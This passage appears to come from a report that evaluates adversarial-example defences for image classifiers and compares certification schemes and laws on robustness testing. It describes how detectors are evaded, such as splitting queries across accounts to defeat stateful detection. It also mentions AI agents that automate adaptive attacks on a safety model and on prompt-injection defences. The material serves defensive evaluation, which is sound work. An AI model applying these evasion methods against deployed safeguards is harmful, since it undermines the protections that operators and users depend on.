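"Efficient Defenses" (Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat, 2017) proposes adding Gaussian noise to the training images and using an activation function that keeps each neuron's output between 0 and 1. Nicolae was also the first author of the paper that introduced ART, so users might expect the library to include this defence. Among ART's preprocessing modules, only Gaussian augmentation corresponds to either part, and it very probably comes from this work. The activation function is part of the network's architecture, which a preprocessing module does not change.

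Carlini and Wagner ran their usual attack on a network with this defence, and it succeeded every time. Noise alone protected the network about as well as noise and the activation function together, so users of the ART module lose little by not having the activation function.

#### The dispute over feature squeezing

He and colleagues also attacked the detector of Xu and colleagues, which compares predictions before and after filtering. The attack succeeded on every image, with an average distance of 4.76 on digits and 0.601 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the detector rated the adversarial images as less suspicious on average than unmodified ones, with mean scores of 0.168 and 0.225 respectively.

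Xu and colleagues replied that the attacker could change any pixel by any amount. With a limit of 0.3 per pixel, they wrote, the attack succeeded on 1% of images when any wrong answer counted and on none when the attacker needed a specific wrong answer. Sharma and Chen's results partly support this reply. Their attacks did not take the filters into account. On digits, repeated FGSM steps reached 100% success only at a budget of 0.9, nearly enough to turn a black pixel white. On CIFAR-10, 100% success required a budget of 0.07, or about 18 brightness levels, more than twice the usual 8.

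The reply is convincing for digits but less so for photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a distance of 0.601 spread evenly over them changes each by less than three brightness steps. Some values will have changed by more, so this does not prove the attack would succeed within a limit of 8 steps. Only a joint attack at the product's own limit can show whether it would, and anyone who ships feature squeezing should run one.

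#### Combining detectors

He and colleagues tested the "any" rule, which MindArmour's EnsembleDetector offers, on three other detectors. They used the highest of the three scores, D(x) = maxⱼ Dⱼ(x), in the combined network G. The average distance between original and adversarial inputs rose from 0.11 without a defence to 0.18, and the changes remained invisible.

The three detectors missed many of the same examples. Examples made to evade the inner-layer detector also evaded the other two 92% and 51% of the time. Combining detectors helps most when they fail on different inputs, and a tester can measure how much their failures overlap by running the examples made against each detector on all the others.

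#### Region-based detection

*Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (2017), the source of MindArmour's RegionBasedDetector, reports much better robustness than existing methods with no loss of accuracy on honest inputs. It invites others to develop attacks against the method. He, Li and Song did so in 2018 with OptMargin, which looks for an image that stays misclassified when someone shifts it slightly. In the notation used above, the objective is roughly

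minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σᵢ ℓ(x′ + vᵢ)

where the vᵢ are a small number of fixed shifts. The survey *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that the resulting images evade region-based classification. Against MindArmour's version, the tester could draw new shifts at each step, as in EOT. The module mishandles images in their usual format, so the tester should first confirm that it runs correctly at all.

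#### Detectors that watch for series of queries

MindArmour's SimilarityDetector comes from *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). The paper says the scheme might give robustness against black-box attackers if users combine it with a defence against transferred examples.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, tested the scheme on CIFAR-10. Their version keeps a separate record for each account and bans an account that sends too many similar images. The attacker first sends one image repeatedly until the account is banned, which takes about 50 queries, and then sends the same image from a second account. If the second account still works, the records are separate, and the attacker can run an ordinary attack and switch accounts after each ban. Six attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of images. Square Attack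 needed an average of 67 queries and two accounts, and HopSkipJump needed 1,063 queries and 21 accounts. Commercial services typically charge $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so even HopSkipJump costs less than two dollars.

SimilarityDetector has no setting for accounts, so the developer decides whether to keep one query record per customer or one for everybody. A shared record stops attackers from evading detection by using several accounts, but Feng and colleagues also broke Blacklight, a newer defence with a shared record. Their method uses the defence's rejections to find the smallest spacing between queries that mostly avoids rejection. It then attacks with that spacing and replaces any query that is still rejected. On CIFAR-10, this raised one attack's success rate from 0% to 99%, using about 1,500 queries per image, compared with about 900 for an undefended model.

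A stricter threshold helped only a little. It raised Blacklight's false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper bounds on detection rates that formalise the trade-off between detection and false alarms. Stateful detection is more useful where accounts are hard to get, for example because customers have to prove their identity. The tester should include that difficulty in the attacker's budget.

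### Attackers without full knowledge

Vendors can object that real attackers rarely know a detector's parameters. Several of these studies tested exactly that. In the ten-detector study, Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker one half of the training data and the defender the other. The attacker trained a copy of the defended network, attacked the copy and replayed the results. The table gives average distances on digits for one detector, which is part of the classifier itself:

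| | Undefended network | Network with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker knows the network | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Attacker has only a copy | 5.1 | 5.3 |

The attacker with only a copy succeeded 98% of the time in both cases. Keeping the network secret more than doubled the distance, but the detector added only 4% to it. The objection is partly right, because secrecy makes attacks harder. But the benefit comes from hiding the classifier, so a vendor should not credit it to the detector.

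The MagNet paper claims robustness only against attackers who know the classifier but not the defence's parameters, so the tests in the table above used that setting. The attacker trained 32 auto-encoders, none of them among the defender's 16, and looked for images that fooled all 32. To allow for differences between the two sets, the attacker's detectors were set to reject 1% of clean images, stricter than the defender's 0.1%. The attack succeeded on 99% to 100% of images. MindArmour's detectors use one auto-encoder each, so an attacker has less to imitate.

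*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that attackers can also approximate a filter, because developers choose from a limited range of common preprocessing steps. A filter is easiest to approximate when a product uses an open-source toolkit's default settings.

Some defences depend on a secret that is harder to guess. Xu and colleagues suggested choosing the filter's settings with cryptographic randomness, and the malware study proposes encrypting inputs with a secret key before classifying them. Another approach alters the scores the attacker sees. According to *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), this preserves the original prediction, whereas filtering the input can reduce accuracy on clean inputs. But altering the scores has no effect on adversarial examples transferred from another model, and attacks such as HopSkipJump don't use the scores.

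A vendor who relies on secrecy should say what is being kept secret, explain how the product protects it and report the result of step 5. Without that result, the objection is only an assumption about attackers.

### False alarms

A detector also has a cost when nobody attacks. Suppose a service receives a million honest inputs and 100 adversarial ones. The table uses the default rates in MindSpore's documentation and assumes that each detector catches every attack:

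| Detector | Default rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimilarityDetector | 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 | 9.1% |
| ErrorBasedDetector | 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |
| SpatialSmoothing | 5% | 50,000 | 100 | 0.2% |

If one input in 10,000 is adversarial, a detector that catches every attack but has a 1% false-alarm rate would give about 100 false alarms for each real one. If an adaptive attacker evades it 99 times in 100, only about one alarm in 10,000 would be real. Whether this is acceptable depends on how each alarm is handled. Asking a user to take another photo takes little effort, but if an employee spends one minute on each alarm, 10,000 alarms take about 167 hours.

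Combining detectors changes these numbers considerably. If detectors make independent mistakes with rates p₁, p₂ and so on, the "any" rule has a false-alarm rate of

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

For small rates, this is close to their sum. Take ErrorBasedDetector and DivergenceBasedDetector at 1% each and SpatialSmoothing at 5%:

| Rule | False alarms per million honest inputs | Detectors the attacker must evade |
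|---|---|---|
| Any | 68,905 | All three |
| Vote (the default) | 1,090 | Two |
| All | 5 | One |

Real detectors are not independent, because an unusual but benign photo can trigger several at once. Compared with independent detectors, they produce fewer false alarms when any one detector can reject an input, and more when all must agree. A tester should therefore measure the combined false-alarm rate directly.

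Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the share of adversarial examples that a detector catches when it flags 1% of clean inputs. Overall accuracy can hide a high false-positive rate. In a test with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, the inner-layer detector that caught 81% of adversarial images and flagged 28% of clean ones would score 76.5%, but it would reject 280,000 of a million clean inputs.

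The test also needs enough benign inputs. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 contains one false alarm on average and could easily contain none or three. With 100,000 inputs, the tester can expect about 100 false alarms, give or take 10. The inputs should resemble the product's real traffic, including blurred, dark and badly cropped images, since these are most likely to cause false alarms.

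### AI agents as testers

*AutoAdvExBench*, the test of AI agents on adaptive attacks, also indicates what such an evaluation costs. Carlini and colleagues gave each agent a defence's code, 1,000 images and a budget, and counted the defence as broken if its accuracy under attack fell below half its clean accuracy. In the first version, from March 2025, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

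That version also recorded where the agents got stuck. The best agent on real research code, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had 51 defences to attack:

| Stage | Defences that reached it |
|---|---|
| The agent can run the defended model | 31 |
| It can compute gradients | 22 |
| A one-step attack works | 13 |
| A many-step attack works | 11 |

Most failures happened when the agents tried to get the code to run or make it differentiable. When gradients existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agents never found a solution. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not have.

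A few months later, in the conference version, Carlini and colleagues reported that the success rate on real defences had risen from 13% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 30% with Claude Opus 4. These are 2025 models, and an evaluator in late 2026 has access to much stronger ones.

The results from 2026 concern language models, but the task is similar. In *Claudini* (2026), agents received a library of existing attacks and a script for scoring new ones, and improved their methods without human help. Against one safety model, the attacks they invented succeeded up to 80% of the time, compared with at most 50% for existing algorithms. *AutoDojo* (2026) automated adaptive attacks on defences against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take control of an AI agent. Five defences had almost completely stopped a fixed set of attacks, but the adaptive attacks got through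 all of them except Progent.

An AI agent can run a first adaptive test of an image defence for a few dollars in model fees, plus computing time and someone to check the result. A buyer can reasonably ask every vendor of a detector or filter for such a test and the attack code. If the agent breaks the defence, anyone can confirm it by running the adversarial images through the product. If the agent fails, that is much weaker evidence, particularly for a less common framework such as MindSpore, where it may have struggled with the code and never properly attacked the defence. The tester should check how far the agent got and have an expert continue from there if it never obtained a useful gradient.

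## What other schemes and laws ask for

A buyer can ask a vendor for an adaptive test, but the vendor has to run one only if a scheme or a law requires it. To find out what a scheme requires, a buyer can ask four questions:

- Does it assess a toolkit, a model, a service or an organisation?
- Which attacks does the tester have to run?
- Who sets the pass mark?
- Does the tester have to adapt an attack to the defence?

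The MindSpore certificates assess a toolkit, name the attacks and use the developer's own pass marks, and their requirements include no adaptive attack.

### Chinese standards for algorithms

*Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms*, a Chinese national standard with the number GB/T 42888-2023, applies to companies that develop machine-learning algorithms or offer services using them. The state bodies for market regulation (SAMR) and standardisation (SAC) issued it in 2023, and it took effect in March 2024. It is a recommended standard, so companies can generally choose whether to follow it, though regulators can use it as a reference for their own assessments. Its two annexes deal with recommendation services, which have little in common with the image classifiers that MindArmour protects.

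The standard probably developed from a 2021 draft by the same committee, *Information security technology-Security specification and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms* (Shangguan, Hu and colleagues, 2021). That draft included procedures for assessing how susceptible an algorithm is to attack. Huawei and CAICT, a state research institute that also evaluates AI products, helped to draft both versions. Companies normally take part in such work, but a buyer who is shown a CAICT evaluation, or a statement that a product meets the national standard, still needs to see the attacks, budgets and results.

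A newer regional standard gives a detailed test method. The Sichuan Cyberspace Security Association's *Assessment specification for security of artificial intelligence algorithms* (2025) covers algorithms used in a system or platform and draws on the national standard for its terms. For classifiers, the main measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attack samples / all attack samples × 100%

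The standard has four security levels and gives example thresholds for each:

| Level | Attack success rate | Average queries for a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Above 30% | Fewer than 5 |
| Standard | At most 30% | At least 5 |
| Enhanced | At most 10% | At least 10 |
| Strict | At most 5% | At least 30 |

Assessors set the thresholds for each application, based on users' needs or expert knowledge. This is better than deriving a pass mark from the developer's own result, because the threshold reflects the model's purpose.

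The example thresholds are hard to interpret without a perturbation budget, and the Sichuan association describes the changes only as hard for people to notice. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench misclassifies about 26% of images under attack at a budget of 8/255, so it would reach only the standard level. The strict level would require about 95% robust accuracy, more than the roughly 90% that people achieved on such images. The same model could reach the strict level with a much smaller budget, so the choice of budget can matter more than the threshold.

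The formula also does not specify whether an image counts as a successful attack if the model had already misclassified it. Huawei's PGD-trained LeNet5 classified 97.86% of unaltered digits correctly and 93.93% of attacked ones. Its attack success rate is 6.1% (enhanced level) if every wrong answer counts, or about 4.0% (strict level) if only newly misclassified images count.

The query threshold is easy to meet. One attack that Feng and colleagues tested needed about 900 queries per image against an undefended CIFAR-10 model, thirty times the minimum for the strict level.

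Assessors then combine the measures into a weighted average, which can hide a poor result. In the worked example, which concerns a text generator, a model-theft rate of 5% earns 95 points, and any overall score of 75 or more is strict. Suppose an assessor scores a classifier in the same way, with equal weights:

| Measure | Result | Points | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 38% | 62 | Basic |
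| Model theft | 10% | 90 | Enhanced |
| Average | – | 76 | Strict |

The classifier gets the highest overall level, although neither of its results reaches that level. A buyer should ask for the attack success rate itself.

#### The required attacks

The Sichuan association requires both white-box and black-box tests. In the white-box test, the tester loads the model, chooses the loss function used in training, computes the gradient for each test image and uses that gradient to make an adversarial example. This avoids the replay fault in MindArmour's tutorial because the examples are newly made for the model being tested.

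But the procedure names no attack and does not require several gradient steps or random starts. A tester could satisfy it with FGSM, even for a model trained on FGSM examples. Because the test uses the training loss, gradient masking could also distort the result. The black-box test could reveal the masking, but only if the tester chooses a strong attack and compares the two results.

Other requirements are closer to good practice. Developers have to use adversarial training. They also have to keep test data separate from training data, which MindArmour's tutorial does not do. Finally, they have to maintain a library of attack tests and add new attacks when they receive verifiable information about them. The library could come to include an adaptive test, but the standard does not require one.

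### Audits, self-tests and badges

Germany's AIC4 catalogue, which the Federal Office for Information Security published in 2021, covers AI services that run in the cloud. An independent auditor examines the provider's controls and writes a report for customers. The security and robustness criteria require the provider to assess threats, test its models against attacks, take countermeasures and deal with the remaining risk.

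The audit's strength is that it covers a service in operation, so an auditor can check whether the provider carried out its tests over several months. A Common Criteria laboratory examines one version of a product. The catalogue sets no minimum robust accuracy for all services, which is reasonable because a spam filter and a medical classifier need different figures. The customer therefore has to read which attacks the provider ran and what results it accepted. A provider that hardens its model with MindArmour cannot use the MindSpore certificate in place of its own testing, because the certificate does not cover the provider's model.

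Singapore's AI Verify is a free toolkit that companies use to test their own models. One of its robustness tools uses Boundary Attack, a black-box method that needs only the model's predicted labels, and compares performance on the original and altered data. Other tools blur images or add effects such as fog and rain. These are useful tests of ordinary reliability, but models handle random bad weather much more easily than changes designed to fool them.

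A defence cannot defeat Boundary Attack just by hiding gradients, because the attack doesn't use them. It starts from an input that the model already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original input, which can take thousands of queries. A short run may stop while the two inputs are still far apart, making the model appear more robust than it is. AI Verify lets the user decide what result is acceptable, and its report is not a certificate.

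Some open-source projects, including ART, display a badge from OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software. The badge certifies development practice, and a project's own maintainers earn it by answering a questionnaire. The criteria include a public code repository, automated tests and a way to report vulnerabilities, but none of them covers adversarial inputs. The badge is therefore relevant to how the developers would handle a bug in ART's feature squeezing, but not to whether feature squeezing stops an attack.

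### International standards for testing and proof

Standards bodies have also published methods that a laboratory could use. KIOS, a research centre in Cyprus, lists the main ones with their scopes. The first part of ISO/IEC 24029 gives background on assessing the robustness of neural networks. The second part, from 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which prove properties of a network instead of testing it on examples.

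One such property is stability, another name for certified robustness. Take the invented two-pixel classifier from the check of MindArmour's tutorial, which is right when a + b − 0.8 is positive. For pixels of 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.2. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, the lowest possible score is

0.2 − 2ε

The classifier is therefore stable at this image for any budget below 0.1, and a tester can skip attacks in that range. At a budget of 0.3, the lowest score is −0.4, the same score the adversarial example in that section reached.

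For a deep network, software calculates such limits layer by layer. The limits usually become less exact with each layer, so the software may fail to prove that an image is safe even when no adversarial example exists. ISO/IEC 24029-2 provides the method, but the user has to choose the budget and the share of images that need a proof.

ETSI, a European standards body, has two technical reports on testing. TR 103 910 covers the testing of machine-learning systems in general, including test types and quality criteria. Its scope does not single out attacks, so ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024) is more useful here. As KIOS summarises it, the 2024 report deals with three things:

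| Part of a security test | Example for an image classifier |
|---|---|
| An approach for generating test cases | PGD with increasing numbers of steps |
| A rule for deciding whether a test case passes | The predicted label stays correct |
| A criterion for when the testing is sufficient | Doubling the number of steps causes almost no new errors |

Many vendors' tests stop after a fixed number of steps and omit the last row. But the report covers individual machine-learning components, not their integration with the rest of the system. A tester would therefore have to add an attack on the whole chain when testing a detector or an input filter.

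### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems, not toolkits. Its strictest product rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as certain tools for recruitment, biometric identification and medical diagnosis. A photo-sorting app would not normally count as high-risk, even if it used the same classifier as a system that did.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to resist attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance. The article mentions adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks.

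A toolkit can help with only part of that list. Adversarial training is a way to prevent successful attacks, and a detector may help to notice them. Responding to an attack, correcting its consequences and limiting further damage depend on the provider's staff and the rest of the system, so a company that installed every module in MindArmour could still have no plan for handling a successful attack.

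Article 15 does not specify a perturbation budget, an attack to test against or a minimum accuracy. The measures have to suit the circumstances and the risks, so the provider must first decide what these are. For most kinds of high-risk system, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself. This gives the provider a lot of freedom, though authorities can examine its technical documentation.

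Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for use of a high-risk system to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested it. A company buying a high-risk image classifier can therefore look there for the robust accuracy, and ask the provider for the attack and perturbation budget if the instructions omit them.

Article 25 of the Act generally requires a supplier of components for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the provider the necessary information and technical access, but it exempts suppliers who publish tools under a free and open-source licence. A provider that relies on an open-source defence may therefore have no legal right to the developers' test results and should plan to run the tests itself.

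### The draft European standard

Harmonised standards turn such general duties into more concrete requirements. If a provider follows one, authorities assume that its system meets the corresponding duties unless there is evidence to the contrary. This presumption of conformity applies only after the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal.

The standard for Article 15's cybersecurity duties, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026, prEN 18282), is still a draft. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. It also uses a wider term, model evasion, for any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. Model evasion would include a conspicuous printed patch, which Huawei's definition of the threat arguably leaves out.

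The draft has a separate clause on each of the five kinds of measure against evasion. Its chapter on testing covers the choice of relevant attacks, test design, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. Another clause covers events after which the system should be tested again. This is an advantage over a certificate for a fixed version, since a developer may retrain a model many times after the first assessment.

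The acceptance criteria are unlikely to include a minimum robust accuracy for every system, because the clause takes up less than a page and the standard has to work for image classifiers, language models and many other systems. CEN-CENELEC also allows a provider to use alternative measures if a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as the provider justifies them in its documentation. The draft does not guarantee protection against every possible attack, so providers that claim conformity will still need to report which attacks they tested and the results.

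CEN-CENELEC should have sent the draft out for comments by August 2025 but did so only in May 2026, according to the draft's page in a standards catalogue. Germany's public comment period ended on 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Publication is planned for 12 January 2027, and the national standards bodies normally have to deal with the comments and vote before then. The vote on a related standard, *Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, closed in June 2026, but that standard concerns how a company organises its work and cannot show how a model behaves under attack.

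When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk duties and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because the standards were not ready. The cybersecurity standard would arrive five months after the first duties under the original timetable, whereas the proposed one would give providers almost eleven months to apply it. For planning a product, the current consolidated text of the Act is a more reliable source than older guides, which still give the original dates.

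### Cybersecurity certificates and the AI Act

Under Article 42, a high-risk system is also presumed to conform if it has a certificate, or a statement of conformity, from a European cybersecurity scheme that the EU has cited in the Official Journal for this purpose. The presumption extends only to the duties in Article 15 that the certificate or statement covers.

The MindSpore certificates do not meet these conditions:

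| Condition in Article 42 | MindSpore certificates |
|---|---|
| A scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act | The Dutch national scheme |
| A high-risk AI system | A toolkit |
| Coverage of the duties in Article 15 | Part of the protection against adversarial examples, and nothing on data poisoning |

A supplier of a high-risk system could still cite the certificate in its technical documentation as one piece of evidence, but presenting it as proof that the system complies with the Act would be wrong.

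Since February 2025, the EU has had its own Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC. It replaces the national schemes for the products it covers, so a certificate issued in one member state is valid in all the others. National bodies had until February 2026 to finish evaluations already under way. Older certificates remain valid until they expire, so the change did not end the two MindSpore certificates. If Huawei wants a new European certificate for MindSpore 2, it will have to go through the EUCC.

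The new scheme may make one old misunderstanding worse. EUCC certificates carry the label "substantial" or "high", depending on how thoroughly the laboratory looked for vulnerabilities:

| Vulnerability analysis in | Ability of the assumed attacker | EUCC label |
|---|---|---|
| EAL2 | Basic | Substantial |
| EAL4 | Enhanced-basic | High |

If Huawei had version 1.9 re-evaluated under the EUCC with the same requirements and depth of analysis, the certificate would be labelled "high". Like an EAL, this label describes only how thorough the examination was. The required accuracy for photographs under PGD would still be 34.84%.

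The EUCC improves what happens after certification by requiring certificate holders to monitor information about vulnerabilities and analyse how a newly found one affects the product. A better attack on adversarially trained models could prompt such an analysis, but the holder could argue that the product still meets its requirements because they mention only the older attacks. For the duty to be useful here, the requirements have to cover new attacks too.

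### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software on the market, including libraries that a company supplies commercially. Its main duties begin on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to assess risks, ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, provide security updates and keep a list of each product's software components. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours.

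For free and open-source software, much depends on who supplies it and why:

| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Volunteer who publishes a library without commercial activity | None |
| Organisation that supports open-source software for commercial use | A security policy and cooperation with authorities |
| Company that sells the software or a product containing it | The full duties of a manufacturer |

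A company that builds MindArmour or ART into a commercial product has to exercise due diligence when choosing the library and report any vulnerability it finds there to the maintainers. For a library whose defences have hardly changed in years, due diligence should include asking whether anyone will answer such a report. Huawei's own position is less clear, because it gives MindSpore away but sells hardware for running it. Whether that makes the toolkit a commercial product depends on the details.

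It is also unclear when an adversarial example reveals a "vulnerability" in the legal sense. The definition covers any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems to include adversarial examples. But almost every image classifier is known to have them, and if each were a known exploitable vulnerability, no company could sell a classifier. A more practical reading is that the manufacturer has to consider such attacks in its risk assessment and reduce the risk to a suitable level. The ordinary rules on fixing faults are easier to apply to a bug in a library, such as the region-based detector stopping with an error on colour images.

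A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided its declaration of conformity demonstrates the required level of protection. The preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act mentions adversarial attacks among the risks that the manufacturer of such a system should consider, but it does not name a particular test.

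### What present defences can support

These laws are worded vaguely partly because of the state of research. In NIST's report *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe the available defences as limited. Most of the evidence for them comes from experiments with known attacks, so a new attack can overturn it. Reliable benchmarks for comparing defences are also scarce. There is a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, so organisations may have to choose which matters more for a given use.

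A law that required complete resistance to adversarial examples would therefore in effect ban most image classifiers. That does not justify leaving out all numbers. A provider can state, for example, that a model keeps 60% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, explain why this is enough for the intended use, and repeat the test every year.

### Adapting the Common Criteria to AI

Researchers have begun to apply ideas from the Common Criteria to AI. In *AI Security Assurance*, Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025) propose a framework in which an assurance profile sets out the system's purpose, risks and requirements, a target of evaluation defines which components the assessor examines, and an assurance level expresses the result.

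The framework's target of evaluation can include the model, the data pipeline, the interfaces and the environment the system runs in. A Common Criteria evaluation of a toolkit leaves most of these to the customer. The framework also continues after the first assessment, with updates when new threats appear.

Unlike an EAL, the assurance level proposed by Shukla and colleagues depends on how well a system is protected. Many buyers wrongly expect an EAL to reflect this too. A system gets a basic level if significant risks remain and a high level if it has strong controls and little remaining risk. But the framework lists adversarial testing without specifying attacks, budgets or a formula for the level, so two assessors could easily reach different results. Shukla and colleagues describe the framework as conceptual and say it still needs validation in practice.

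#### A shared protection profile

A protection profile for adversarial defences could replace the blanks in Huawei's template with the same entries for every developer:

| Item | Possible entry for small colour photographs |
|---|---|
| Target | A named network, hardened with the toolkit's documented settings |
| Budget | 8/255 per pixel |
| Attacks | AutoAttack, plus an adaptive attack that the laboratory designs |
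| Test data | 10,000 images that played no part in training |
| Minimum result | One figure for clean accuracy and one for robust accuracy, both independent of the developer's own results |
| Review | Every year, or after a stronger attack appears |

This would stop a developer from lowering its own pass mark by measuring a poor result. But developers might tune their defences to the chosen network and dataset, as happens with public benchmarks, and a minimum accuracy that suits one use could be too low for another. The strength of the adaptive attack would depend on the laboratory's skill, so the certification report would need to describe the attack well enough for outsiders to judge it.

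#### Rating the effort of an attack

Laboratories already rate how much effort an attack takes. For version 3.1 of the Common Criteria, their handbook awards points for five factors. An adaptive attack on an open-source image defence might get the following rating:

| Factor | Assumption | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to one week | 1 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 |
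| Opportunity | Unlimited access to a copy | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 |
| Total | – | 7 |

A total of up to 9 counts as "basic", and even an EAL2 evaluation assumes an attacker at that level. If an AI agent lets a person with ordinary skills do the work in a day, the total falls to 3. A laboratory therefore does not need a higher EAL to consider adaptive attacks, but the MindSpore certificates lack a functional requirement that such an attack could violate.

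The scale also fits this kind of attack poorly because it was designed for weaknesses that an attacker either can or cannot exploit, whereas an attack on a classifier works on some images and fails on others. An attack that fools a model on 5% of images could get the same 7 points as one that fools it on 95%. An AI-specific rating would need to combine the attacker's effort with the success rate and the perturbation budget, for example "one expert week to reduce accuracy to 20% at 8/255".

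Such an adaptation already exists for smart cards. Evaluators have their own guidance on rating attacks because the general scale did not suit physical attacks on chips, and the EUCC has adopted that guidance. Similar guidance for machine learning would let laboratories compare results without waiting for a new edition of the whole standard.

### The schemes compared

The table includes only schemes and laws that address adversarial inputs or robustness against them. The Sichuan standard represents the Chinese approach because it contains the detailed test method.

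| Scheme or law | What it assesses | Required attacks | Who sets the pass mark | Adaptive attack required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindSpore's Common Criteria certificates | A toolkit | Named attacks, including FGSM and PGD | Huawei | Not in the requirements |
| Sichuan association | An algorithm in a system or platform | White-box and black-box, with none named for classifiers | The assessor, from users' needs or expert knowledge | No |
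| AIC4 | A cloud service | Attacks that follow from the provider's threat assessment | The provider | The customer should check the audit report |
| AI Verify | A model | Boundary Attack in one of its tools | The user | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | A neural network | None, because it uses proofs | The user | Unnecessary within the proven range |
| ETSI, security testing report | A machine-learning component | The tester chooses | The tester | The tester decides |
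| AI Act, Article 15 | A high-risk AI system | None named | The provider, subject to checks by authorities | Not explicitly |
| CEN-CENELEC, draft prEN 18282 | A high-risk AI system | Attacks relevant to the system | The provider, within the draft's acceptance criteria | Tests must consider the attacker's knowledge |
| EUCC | A product | Depends on the security target | The developer, or a protection profile | Only if the requirements call for it |
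| Cyber Resilience Act | A product with software or hardware | None named | The manufacturer, through its risk assessment | Not explicitly |
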